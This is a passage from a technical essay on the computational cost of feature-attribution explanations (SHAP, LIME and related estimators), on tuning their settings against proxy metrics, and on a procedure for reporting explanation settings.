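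The rule bounds the error of each score, whereas S-LIME's stopping rule tests whether the selection of features is stable. A user who cares about the order of the scores still needs to check it. At t = 0.01 in this example, the standard error can be as large as 0.004, so two regions with scores 0.005 apart could easily appear in the wrong order.

### Drawing masks of every size

KernelSHAP's published sampling rule strongly favours masks that keep or remove very few regions. With 49 regions, 23% of its masks keep or remove exactly one region, and only 9% keep between 20 and 29. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP first picks the number of regions to keep, with every number from 1 to 48 equally likely, and then picks the regions. With this method, 4% of masks keep or remove exactly one region, and 21% keep between 20 and 29.

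This rule comes from the leverage score, which measures how much one row of data influences a regression. Musco and Witter proved that all masks of the same size have the same leverage score and that the scores add up to the same total for every size. Weights in the regression correct for the new sampling, so Leverage SHAP converges to the same Shapley values as KernelSHAP and differs only in precision.

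The comparison of the estimators used tree models on eight datasets, because another algorithm, TreeSHAP, can calculate exact Shapley values for tree models. The next table gives the median squared error, relative to the squared size of the exact values, with ten model calls per feature.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP, unpaired | KernelSHAP, SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.041 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
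| Independent (synthetic) | 0.021 | 0.0046 | 0.0023 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities (crime rates) | 0.088 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

On average, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the SHAP library's version. Doubling the number of masks would reduce the error by about as much. On the crime data, the typical error fell from 13% to 10% of the overall size of the scores.

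Musco and Witter also proved that the number of calls needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of regions. For n regions, it grows in proportion to n × log n, plus a term that depends on the required accuracy. The guarantee is weaker for models that a linear surrogate fits badly, and in their experiments every regression method's error rose as the fit got worse.

### Modelling interactions and choosing masks one pair at a time

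When three or more regions interact, a straight line may no longer fit even the odd part of the output. OddSHAP, an estimator proposed by Fumagalli and colleagues, adds terms for odd-sized groups of three or more regions. It first fits boosted decision trees to the recorded masks and outputs to find the groups with the largest effects, then estimates those effects by regression. The number of masks per term is a new setting. At the default of 10, a run with 10,000 masks can use about 1,000 terms.

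They compared 11 estimators with roughly 100 calls per region. The table shows some of the squared errors as multiples of Leverage SHAP's.

| Explained model | Regions | Calls | Random orders | RegressionMSR | FFD-RD | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 8.1 | 0.40 | 21 | 0.60 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 16 | 1,705 | 3.4 | 0.29 | 15 | 0.37 |
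| Boosted trees, cancer data | 30 | 2,281 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Boosted trees, crime data | 101 | 11,126 | 3.6 | 0.75 | – | 0.17 |

The "Random orders" column is for the most direct way to estimate Shapley values, which is to add regions in a random order and average their effects. RegressionMSR also fits boosted trees but corrects for the trees' errors. It did slightly better than OddSHAP on the two neural networks. On the crime data, Leverage SHAP would need about six times as many masks to match OddSHAP.

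These gains depend on having enough masks. With fewer than ten per region, or 490 for a photograph with 49 regions, OddSHAP returns the boosted trees' own Shapley values, which describe the trees rather than the model being explained. Using too many terms in the regression also makes the estimates less accurate, because the regression starts to fit random error.

The sampling rules described so far set how many regions to keep but not which ones. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses earlier outputs to choose the next mask. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for every untried mask and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the model being explained on the mask that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. If a region has hardly changed the output so far, the Gaussian process predicts similar outputs for masks that differ only in that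 region, so varying other regions can reveal more.

Choosing masks this way takes a lot of computation. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) found that ShaplEIG needed up to 23 hours for one run of 2,048 calls. Their faster version chooses masks in pairs, models only the odd part and refits the Gaussian process only when the number of calls reaches a power of two. For a crime model with 101 features, this cut the computation between calls from 18 hours to less than a minute, with similar accuracy.

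ShapleyOG had the lowest average error of the methods Rundel and colleagues compared at every budget from 256 to 8,192 calls, and it matched OddSHAP with up to about half as many calls. The 15 test models included tabular, image and language models. ShapleyOG ranked second or third on some models with few features, and they don't know why.

Whether ShapleyOG saves time depends on how long a call takes. Suppose it takes a minute to choose 2,048 masks, and OddSHAP would need 4,096 masks for the same error, which is the best case for ShapleyOG. At 0.1 seconds per call, ShapleyOG takes about 265 seconds and OddSHAP about 410. At 0.01 seconds, they take about 80 and 41. Rundel and colleagues likewise found that adaptive choice is worthwhile when a call takes about a tenth of a second or more. A small image classifier that processes photographs in batches is much faster than that, but a large language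 model usually isn't. With a paid model, fewer calls also lower the bill.

Masks chosen adaptively can sometimes still be batched. Between two refits, ShapleyOG's choices depend on which masks it has tried but not on their outputs, so a program could choose all the masks up to the next refit and send them together.

### Assuming that only a few passages matter

Suppose a language model answers a question from a document of 500 sentences but uses only five of them. An ordinary regression needs at least 500 masks to determine 500 scores. The lasso, which pushes small weights to zero, can manage with fewer. In favourable conditions, the number of masks it needs grows roughly with

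k × log(d / k)

where k of the d sentences matter. If k stays at five, going from 50 sentences to 500 about doubles the number instead of multiplying it by ten.

*ContextCite* (2024) applies this idea to the passages in a language model's context. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Keep or remove each passage at random to make a set of masks.
2. Run the model once on each shortened context and record the probability of its original response, on the log-odds scale.
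3. Fit a lasso regression that predicts the changes in these values from the masks.
4. Use the weights as the passages' scores.

The model doesn't have to write a new answer for each mask, so each call takes less computation. However, the user needs the probability of a given response, which some paid services don't provide.

According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), the lasso can work with fewer masks than passages because a language model often relies on only a few of the passages. ContextCite tested this assumption with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each from a news dataset and a question-answering dataset. It split the responses into sentences and counted a passage as relevant to a sentence if removing that passage alone changed the sentence's probability by at least a factor of two. This test can make a model's reliance look sparser than it is, because two passages that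 state the same fact, like the two sheep, may both count as irrelevant.

The assumption fails when many passages each contribute a little, as they might in a summary of a long report. The lasso then keeps the strongest few and sets the other scores to zero, so the explanation looks like one for an answer that used only those few. A stronger penalty removes more passages, so its strength partly determines what the scores mean. A user can check the explanation by setting aside some of the masks and seeing how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs for them. If the predictions are poor, or if new passages keep appearing in the explanation as the number of masks grows, a short list is misleading.

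A smaller language model can also replace the one that wrote the answer. The number of calls stays the same, but each call takes less compute. *AttriBoT* found that the smaller the replacement model, the less faithful the scores were to the original model.

### Assuming that only a few interactions matter

SPEX and ProxySPEX (both 2025) assume that few interactions matter, rather than few regions. They write the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of regions. A group's term has a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of its regions and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. For the sheep photograph, the sum is

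v = 0.65 − 0.20 × sign(A) − 0.20 × sign(B) − 0.15 × sign(A, B)

With only sheep A, sign(A) and sign(A, B) are −1 and sign(B) is +1, so the output is 0.65 + 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.80, which is correct. The same four coefficients reproduce the output for every mask. If the photograph had 47 regions of grass instead of one, four would still be enough for all 563 trillion masks. An algorithm that can find the few large terms needs the model's output for only a tiny fraction of the masks.

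The last term also shows that the two sheep largely substitute for each other, which the two scores of 0.40 do not show. This term belongs to the even part of the output, so it does not affect the Shapley values.

OddSHAP finds the large terms with ProxySPEX, which fits boosted trees to identify them. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested FFD-RD, which treats all interactions of five or more regions as zero. In the earlier comparison, its error was one fiftieth of Leverage SHAP's on the cancer data, but 15 and 21 times Leverage SHAP's on the two neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues found that the interactions it sets to zero are negligible in most of the tree models but strong in the neural networks. A benchmark that uses only tree models can therefore make such a method look much better than it would be for photographs or text.

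Small regions probably make the problem worse, because cutting a sheep into pieces creates interactions among all the pieces.

### Training a network to produce the scores

All the estimators above start from scratch for each input. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains a second network that takes an input and returns its scores in one pass. During training, the program repeatedly picks an input and a mask, adds up the scores of the kept regions, compares the sum with the explained model's output for the masked input, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This doesn't require finished explanations to train on. If the masks are drawn according to the Shapley kernel, the scores approach the Shapley values.

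Stochastic amortization, from 2024, instead uses a few model calls to compute a noisy explanation for each of many inputs, then trains the network to predict those explanations. Random errors in them tend to cancel because the network has to fit many similar inputs at once, but the network would learn any systematic error.

If training costs T calls and an ordinary explanation costs N, the network pays for itself after

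T / N inputs

Suppose training uses 50,000 photographs with 200 masks each, which takes ten million model calls. If an ordinary explanation takes 2,000 calls, training saves calls overall only after 5,000 explanations. If a better estimator needs only 1,000 calls per explanation, that threshold rises to 10,000. A hospital that explains 20 scans a day would take 250 days to reach 5,000, so if it replaced its diagnostic model every six months, training would use more calls than it saved. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the second network.

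The network saves model calls only while the explained model and the definition settings stay the same. Comparing grey with blur requires two trained networks, whereas an ordinary explainer can simply be run again. The network may also do badly on inputs unlike those it trained on, which are often the ones a user most wants to understand. It gives the same scores every time it runs on an input, so the usual check with several seeds wouldn't reveal the error. The user has to compare some of its scores with ordinary explanations. If these checks take c calls per input on average, the break-even point rises to T / (N − c).

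### Explaining only some inputs

Mikriukov and colleagues save model calls by skipping inputs the model is uncertain about. For a random forest, they measure uncertainty by how much the trees disagree, which requires no extra calls. For a neural network, they run the model 50 times with random parts switched off and measure how much the predictions vary.

They tested the rule on 500 inputs from each of three datasets, adding ten levels of random noise. An explanation counted as stable if its feature ranking before and after the noise had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.7. For the random forest, they used TreeSHAP. Skipping the most uncertain half of the inputs raised the share of stable explanations from about 81% to 99.6% for dry beans, from about 88% to 100% for rice and from about 65% to 73.5% for wine. The shares without skipping are inferred from their figures. The rule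 also discarded many stable explanations, including about 40% of those for beans.

TreeSHAP takes little compute, so skipping it saves little. The results for a neural network with LIME and 5,000 perturbed inputs are more relevant to a user with limited compute. The table shows the average rank correlation.

| Share of inputs skipped | Relative cost | Wine | Beans | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.747 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
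| 50% | 51% | 0.725 | 0.692 | 0.811 |
| 70% | 31% | 0.722 | 0.712 | 0.828 |

Skipping half the inputs at random would also halve the number of model calls, so the uncertainty estimate is worthwhile only if the remaining explanations are better. They were for beans and rice but not for wine. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the weak result for wine to noisy quality ratings, which make the model's uncertainty high almost everywhere. A user should therefore test the rule on a small sample first.

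They also report that removing the top-ranked features changed the prediction more when the model was confident than when it was uncertain, and they take this as evidence that the explanations of confident predictions are more faithful. This evidence is weaker than it appears because they measured the change in log-odds, which can drop further when the prediction starts out confident. Removing random features from the same inputs would show how much of the difference comes from confidence alone.

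If every input needs an explanation, Mikriukov and colleagues propose using a cheap method for the certain inputs and an expensive one for the rest. Suppose the uncertainty estimate takes 50 calls, a cheap explanation 500 and a full one 5,000, and 30% of the inputs get the full one. The average is

50 + 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,900 calls

or 38% of the cost of explaining everything fully. The two explanations should differ only in the number of masks, because scores from different methods may measure different things. More masks also won't help if an explanation changes because the model itself reacts differently to a slightly altered input. That kind of instability is not random error in the estimate.

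### Using gradients when the weights are available

Someone who has the model's weights can avoid most calls by using a gradient method. Mikriukov and colleagues, for example, used 20 noisy copies of each input for SmoothGrad and 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, compared with 5,000 perturbed inputs for LIME. For decision trees, TreeSHAP doesn't need to sample masks.

However, a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, not of a removal. If one sheep is enough to bring the "cow" probability close to its maximum, a tiny change to either sheep has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero for both.

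Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph:

score = (pixel − blank pixel) × average gradient along the path

The blank image is again replacement content, and its colour affects the scores. If it is black, the first factor is close to zero for every pixel of a black sheep, so the sheep gets a score near zero even if the prediction depends heavily on it.

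Methods that use a network's internal features also depend on its design. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and related methods were best at locating objects, as measured by the usual box test, on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with a simplified form of attention. A stricter test with exact object outlines showed that much of their advantage came from the box test. Two methods that trace attention through the network worked on only one of the seven transformers. Occlusion, RISE and LIME ran on all eight models in the benchmark because they need only the outputs.

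A user who has the model's weights can make a gradient map first and then remove its ten highest-scoring regions one after another. This takes 11 model calls, including one for the unaltered photograph, and shows whether removing those regions changes the prediction.

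## Tuning the settings and what the search costs

Nobody has "perfect" attribution scores to compare an explanation with, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Users therefore can't tune an explanation method as they would an image classifier, by counting how many labelled photographs each setting gets right. They have to optimise a proxy, such as the deletion test or SRG, and hope that a setting with a better proxy score also gives better explanations. Most proxies need additional model calls. They also have their own settings, such as the replacement content and the number of steps, which affect the result of the search.

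Precision settings, such as the number of masks, are easier to tune because they have a right answer. A user can run the explainer with 50,000 masks on each of ten photographs, then look for the smallest number of masks that gives nearly the same scores. This takes 500,000 calls to the model, and the shorter runs can reuse parts of the long one without further calls. The long run estimates the same quantity as the short ones, so no proxy is needed. There is no such reference for choosing between grey and blur.

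### The budget for one search

Suppose a user tunes LIME on 100 photographs and tries three region counts, three kinds of replacement content and three kernel widths, which makes 27 combinations. To average out random error, the user runs each combination with five seeds. One explanation takes 1,000 model calls, and evaluating it takes another 20, which is enough for SRG with ten steps in each direction. The search then takes

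27 × 5 × 100 × (1,000 + 20) = 13.77 million calls

Explaining the 100 photographs once takes 100,000 calls, so the search takes about 138 times as many. At 5 milliseconds per call, the search would run for 19 hours. If the inputs were texts of 200 tokens and the model cost $1 per million tokens, the search would cost about $2,750 and the 100 explanations $20.

Stored outputs reduce this total considerably, because all three kernel widths can share them. Different regions or replacement content produce different images, which need new calls. That leaves nine combinations to run instead of 27, although all 27 still need evaluating because each width may rank the regions differently:

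9 × 5 × 100 × 1,000 + 27 × 5 × 100 × 20 = 4.77 million calls

The strength of LIME's penalty can also be varied without running the model again, and so can the number of masks, because the first 250 of 1,000 random masks can be used as a smaller run. An explainer such as GLIME, which builds the kernel into the sampling, loses part of this advantage because each kernel width needs different masks.

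The user can also reduce computation by not running all five seeds for every combination. Random error largely cancels in an average over 100 photographs, so the user can compare all the combinations with one seed and then repeat only the best few with more.

| Plan | Calls for explanations | Calls for evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every combination from scratch | 13,500,000 | 270,000 | 13,770,000 |
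| Refit kernel widths on stored outputs | 4,500,000 | 270,000 | 4,770,000 |
| The same with one seed | 900,000 | 54,000 | 954,000 |
| No tuning | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Some proxies take more model calls to compute than the explanation they evaluate. Gevaert and colleagues list the number of calls needed for each of 13 metrics. For a deletion test, that number depends only on the number of steps, but measuring how much explanations change when the input changes slightly requires running the explainer again on every altered input. With three altered copies, evaluating a 1,000-call explanation takes 3,000 calls.

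In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan proposes a metric that checks whether the regions that most affect the prediction also most affect the explanation. The metric requires explaining 5,000 masked versions of each image, so an explainer that makes 1,000 model calls per explanation would need five million calls per image. Tan left out LIME and similar methods because they would need too much computation, and tested only methods that use the network's internals.

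### What published searches cost

Pihlgren and Främling needed close to a billion model calls to compare their 300 or so pipelines on 1,000 photographs. At 1,000 images per second, that is more than 11 days of computation. Some of the pipelines shared stored outputs, but complete sharing might have saved much more. The listed settings come to roughly 105 million different masked images, plus 12 million calls for SRG. (The study also included some runs on a larger set of photographs, which may account for part of the difference.)

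Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, tested 4,744 configurations of explanation methods on photographs of skin lesions and on credit records. LIME accounted for 4,530 of them because it has by far the most settings. For LIME on images, they combined eight penalty strengths, four kernel widths, three fill colours, eight segmentations and two levels of smoothing before segmentation, which makes 1,536 configurations. Each used 1,024 samples, so running all of them from scratch would take 1.57 million model calls per photograph. But only the fill colour, segmentation and smoothing change the perturbed images, and these settings have 48 combinations, so 49,152 calls per photograph would be enough if the model's outputs were reused.

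Iselborn and colleagues were mainly interested in the cost of evaluation. A common proxy, Infidelity, adds random noise to some of the features and compares the actual change in the output with the change that the scores predict:

Infidelity = average of [ Σ score(i) × change in feature i − actual change in output ]²

Lower values are better. Because the noise is random, the estimate also has random error. Iselborn and colleagues used 640 noisy versions of each skin photograph, and an evaluation run took an average of 4,925 seconds on a large graphics processor. If each of the 1,536 LIME configurations took that long, evaluating them all would take about 88 days.

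Directed Prediction Change (DPC) modifies the deletion test. For example, say a credit model's output rises with income, and an applicant earns less than average. An explanation that correctly describes the model's local slope gives income a positive score. The deletion test then replaces the applicant's income with the higher average, and the output rises. The test counts the score as wrong because removing a positive feature should have lowered the output. DPC also takes into account the sign of the score and whether the feature went up or down, so a rise that the score predicted counts in the explanation's favour. It removes features in both orders, with 20 steps each, which requires 40 calls to the model. A run took 594 seconds on average, or 11 days for 1,536 configurations. Repeating DPC on the same explanation always gives the same result.

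DPC is much faster than Infidelity for a single explanation, but Infidelity can take fewer calls in a large search. The noise in Infidelity doesn't depend on the explanation, so a user can store the outputs for 640 noisy versions of each photograph and evaluate every configuration against them. In the budget above, this would take 64,000 calls for all 13,500 explanations. DPC removes features in the order of their scores, so each new ranking needs new calls, up to 540,000 in total.

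### OptiLIME, AutoXAI and o-MEGA

Several programs automate the search. OptiLIME, from 2020, searches for a LIME kernel width. Kernel width is the setting that takes the least computation to search, because every candidate width can use the same stored model outputs.

The surrogate's fit is an unreliable measure to optimise in a search over kernel widths, though calculating it takes no further model calls. A very narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to a few masks, and a surrogate with 50 scores can fit a few masks almost perfectly, whatever the model does. Testing the surrogate's predictions on masks set aside from the fitting avoids this problem, but the fits at two widths still aren't comparable, because each width weights the masks differently and so defines a different fitting problem.

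AutoXAI, which Cugny and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses between methods as well as settings. According to Kriš and colleagues, it optimises objectives defined by the user but handles only tables and two methods, SHAP and LIME. They extended the idea to text in o-MEGA, which they used to explain matches between social media posts and fact-checked claims.

o-MEGA chooses among 11 methods and their settings. Its objective is a weighted average of faithfulness, measured by removing words, and plausibility, measured by how well the highlighted words agree with those that people marked. Five annotators marked the relevant passages, which gave 512 usable pairs of posts and claims. The search uses an existing optimisation library, Optuna. One of Optuna's strategies, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), uses the results of earlier trials to pick settings that look promising.

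| Method | Combined score | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.963 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.797 | 0.627 | 0.967 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.794 | 0.621 | 0.966 |
| LIME | 0.781 | 0.599 | 0.962 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.757 | 0.563 | 0.952 |

Kriš and colleagues recommend occlusion for this task. The two objectives have equal weights, but plausibility practically decides the ranking because it varies by 0.32 across all 11 methods, while faithfulness varies by 0.04. The search therefore mostly selects explanations that look like the annotators' answers. This may suit a fact-checker who wants to find the relevant sentence quickly. Someone looking for faults in the model should set the plausibility weight to zero, because an explanation that reveals a fault will often highlight words that no annotator would mark.

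There is little evidence that the search works well. With a single combined objective, TPE found the same best method and score in 14 trials as an exhaustive search of all 35 configurations, and took 23 minutes instead of 67. But four of the 14 trials were duplicates, so TPE tried ten different configurations, and ten picked at random would include the best one 29% of the time. The paper also gives only one result per search strategy.

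The recommended method also varied. Both of these searches selected Saliency, but when the program treated faithfulness and plausibility as separate objectives, the exhaustive search and TPE selected occlusion, and two evolutionary strategies again selected Saliency. Kriš and colleagues don't compare the tuned configurations with the methods' default settings, so their results don't show how much tuning helps.

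### Weaknesses of the proxies

A search is only as good as the metric it optimises, and some metrics hardly distinguish one explanation from another. Faithfulness Correlation, for example, repeatedly removes a random set of pixels and records the sum of their scores and the change in the output. It then calculates the correlation between the two. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the average correlations for all methods and classifiers lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no consistent ranking of the methods across the eight classifiers (p = 0.57).

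The metric's settings explain much of this. To save computing time, Nishankar and colleagues repeated the removal 20 times per image instead of the software's default of 100. A correlation across 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 1 / √19 = 0.23, and the typical standard deviation in the benchmark was 0.234, so the value for a single image was almost entirely noise. Each removal also affected only 224 scattered pixels, or 0.4% of the image, which probably changed the output very little. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration. Anyone who needs the metric should at least try larger removals and more repetitions before using it to tune anything.

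A metric that separates methods clearly isn't necessarily a better guide. Sparseness, which measures how concentrated a map is, separated the methods in the benchmark most clearly. LIME scored highest, but Nishankar and colleagues warn that this partly reflects its coarse regions. A user who tuned for sparseness could raise the score just by choosing coarser regions.

The replacement content used in the test causes a more serious problem. Blücher and colleagues got many different rankings from the deletion and insertion tests when they changed the replacement, the number of regions and the model. Gevaert and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2020 by Tomsett and colleagues, who compared replacing pixels with zeros and replacing them with random noise. The test also tends to favour the scores of an explainer that uses the same replacement as the test.

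Suppose a credit model adds one point for every £1,000 of income and three points for every year at the current address. An applicant earns £40,000 and has lived there for five years, so the output is 55. The bank's average customer earns £38,000 and has lived at their address for one year. If the explainer replaces values with zero, income scores 40 and the address scores 15. If it replaces them with the averages, income scores 2 and the address scores 12. The deletion test removes the higher-scoring feature first, and a lower average output is better.

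| Explainer's replacement | Removed first | Outputs, test with zeros | Average | Outputs, test with averages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Income | 55, 15, 0 | 23.3 | 55, 53, 41 | 49.7 |
| Customers' average | Years at address | 55, 40, 0 | 31.7 | 55, 43, 41 | 46.3 |

Each explainer does better in the test that uses its own replacement. A search would therefore select whichever replacement its test uses, such as zeros or averages, regardless of which comparison the applicant needs. Pihlgren and Främling avoided part of this problem by using almost the same replacement in every pipeline. But their SRG test also filled removed pixels with an average colour, so a test that uses blur or inpainting may give different results.

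Other effects can outweigh the advantage of using the same replacement in the explanation as in the test. When Iselborn and colleagues used LIME to explain a linear classifier of skin photographs, the configurations with high DPC scores filled removed segments with the photograph's average colour, even though the DPC test itself used the dataset's average. The configurations that scored best on Infidelity used the dataset's average. Iselborn and colleagues trust DPC more here because they regard the photograph's own average as more local. That preference is reasonable for someone who wants to explain local behaviour, but it rests on a view of what the explanation should show, not on evidence from either metric.

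A metric also has to measure the same kind of effect as the explanation. For linear models, the gradient gives the exact weight of every feature, yet in Iselborn and colleagues' experiments it did hardly better than random scores on the ordinary deletion test. Scores do better on that test if they reflect the difference between the input and the replacement, as Shapley values do, but the gradient does not include that difference. The gradient did much better on DPC. A user who tuned for the wrong metric could reject a correct explanation.

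Infidelity and DPC also rank blank explanations differently. Some LIME configurations had such a strong penalty that their explanations were blank, with all scores close to zero. These ranked last on Infidelity, but on DPC they had values near zero and ranked above some other configurations. This is partly because DPC uses only the signs and order of the scores, while Infidelity also depends on their size. Iselborn and colleagues prefer DPC's result because a user can recognise a blank explanation but may believe a plausible wrong one. That is a fair point about users, but a configuration ranks above a blank explanation on Infidelity only if its scores predict the output changes better than assuming no change.

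### Is automatic tuning possible without an agreed metric?

Tětková and colleagues conclude from their work on barley grains that "automatic hyperparameter tuning is not possible for explanations", because no single metric measures how good an explanation is overall. They still think the settings matter. On grains with missing skin, three versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation that differed only in their rules for passing relevance back through the network ranked first, fourth and thirteenth out of 14 overall.

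To produce that ranking, Tětková and colleagues combined 12 metrics by averaging the reciprocals of a method's ranks:

combined score = average of (1 / rank)

The combined ranking averaged the reciprocals of each method's ranks, first within three groups of metrics and then across the groups, so that a group with many metrics would not dominate. The choice of formula can change which method ranks higher. A method that comes first on one metric and tenth on another scores 0.55, while one that comes second on both scores 0.50. If the ranks themselves were averaged, the method that comes second on both would rank higher, with an average of 2 against 5.5. The combined ranking also depended on the task: occlusion came third for missing skin but twelfth for a fungal infection of the same kind of grain.

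Multi-objective search keeps the metrics separate. It discards a configuration if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The remaining configurations form the Pareto set, from which a person chooses. Iselborn and colleagues found small Pareto sets when tuning LIME on Infidelity and DPC, which they take as a sign that the two metrics largely agree on the best settings.

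Small Pareto sets are weak evidence of agreement, however. If two metrics were completely unrelated, the expected number of configurations in the Pareto set would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

for n configurations, which is only about 7 for 729 and 8 for 1,536. The next table compares this with the actual numbers. Agreement is the rank correlation between the two metrics, with the sign chosen so that 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

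| Explained model | LIME configurations | Pareto set | Expected for unrelated metrics | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, linear | 729 | 9 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Credit, neural network | 729 | 21 | 7 | −0.70 |
| Skin photographs, linear | 1,536 | 11 | 8 | 0.07 |
| Skin photographs, Inception | 1,536 | 13 | 8 | 0.64 |

All four Pareto sets are larger than would be expected if the metrics were unrelated. For the neural network on credit data, configurations that did well on one metric tended to do badly on the other. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to outliers and to the narrow range of the Infidelity values, many of which were nearly identical. They may be right, but a user who tuned only for Infidelity would have had no warning that the chosen configuration might do badly on the other metric.

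A small Pareto set is still useful because it leaves a person 13 candidates to inspect instead of 1,536. But it always includes the configuration with the best score on each metric, even if one of the metrics measures nothing relevant. Tětková and colleagues are right that no search can identify the best explanation in general, but their conclusion is too strong for precision settings, where a long run provides a reference, and for settings that do badly on every metric a user cares about. Their conclusion holds for the choice of replacement content, because the metrics also use replacement content of their own.

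### Choosing the picture one likes

Many users try several settings and keep the one whose map makes the most sense, without calculating a metric. Iselborn and colleagues warn that people who judge explanations this way are prone to confirmation bias and tend to favor plausible explanations over faithful ones.

The danger grows with the number of settings. Suppose a classifier relies on the background, and each setting has a 30% chance of making the animal the brightest region anyway, through random error or an unsuitable replacement. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five settings does so is

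1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 83%

A user who expects the classifier to rely on the animal will probably find a map that confirms this expectation. The user would then discard the maps that revealed the fault in a classifier like the one in the first section, which recognised wolves by the snow.

Inspecting the regions before running the explainer is safer. Tětková and colleagues judged their segmentations by how they divided the grain, which anyone can check without knowing the scores. Looking at a few masked images is just as safe and can show that a blur leaves the object recognisable.

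*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions about a highlighted area of a tissue slide: whether changing the area changes the model's prediction, and whether a pathologist finds it medically meaningful. A map can pass the first check and fail the second, for example if the prediction depends on the edge of the slide. This suggests a problem with the model, and changing the explainer's settings until the map looks better would hide it.

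### A procedure for tuning and reporting

The following procedure uses tuning only where it can improve an explanation without changing the question.

1. **Write down the question and fix the definition settings.** "What would the model return if this applicant had an average income?" calls for the average as the replacement, and no metric should be allowed to change it to zero. Innani and colleagues similarly organise their recommendations around five clinical questions instead of looking for one best method. They also warn that covering part of a slide with a flat colour creates artefacts that don't look like tissue. If the question is how a diagnosis depends on a tumour, healthy tissue is therefore a more suitable replacement than grey. The question should also determine the output to explain and the size of the regions.

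2. **Set the precision.** Increase the number of masks until runs with different seeds agree closely enough for the decision at hand. This needs only a few inputs.

3. **Tune what is still open on separate inputs.** Several segmentation algorithms may suit the question equally well, for example. Choose the metric and its settings before looking at any results, and include random scores in the comparison. If the metric can't distinguish the explainer from random scores, it can't guide the search. Then evaluate the winner on inputs that played no part in the choice. If 27 settings are equally good and their measured averages have independent random errors, the best will look better than the rest by about two standard errors. With 1,536 settings the advantage is more than three standard errors.

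4. **Try a few plausible alternatives on the input that needs explaining.** Two region counts and three replacements take 6,000 calls at 1,000 per explanation, and several kernel widths can share the stored outputs. An alternative should be a reasonable answer to the same question. A blur that leaves the sheep visible is not a reasonable way to find out what happens without the sheep.

5. **Report the range.** For the applicant above, the years at the current address contribute 12 to 15 points under the two replacements, while income contributes 2 to 40. If the question leaves open whether to compare the applicant with an average customer or with someone who has neither income nor time at the address, the report should give both figures and say which comparison each one makes. Reporting only their average, 21 points for income, would describe neither comparison.

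6. **List every setting.** The list should include the model version and the explained output, the segmentation algorithm with its parameters, the replacement content, the rule for drawing masks and their number, the kernel width with its distance measure, the penalty and the seeds. If the user tuned anything, the list also needs the metric with its own replacement content and number of steps, the inputs used for tuning, and the number of settings tried.

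The tuning in the third step is worthwhile mainly for someone who will explain many inputs. The search with stored outputs took 4.77 million calls, enough for 4,770 explanations. A hospital that explains 20 scans a day would take eight months to make that many calls. For a single disputed decision, the 6,000 calls in the fourth step are more useful, because they show how much that explanation depends on the settings.
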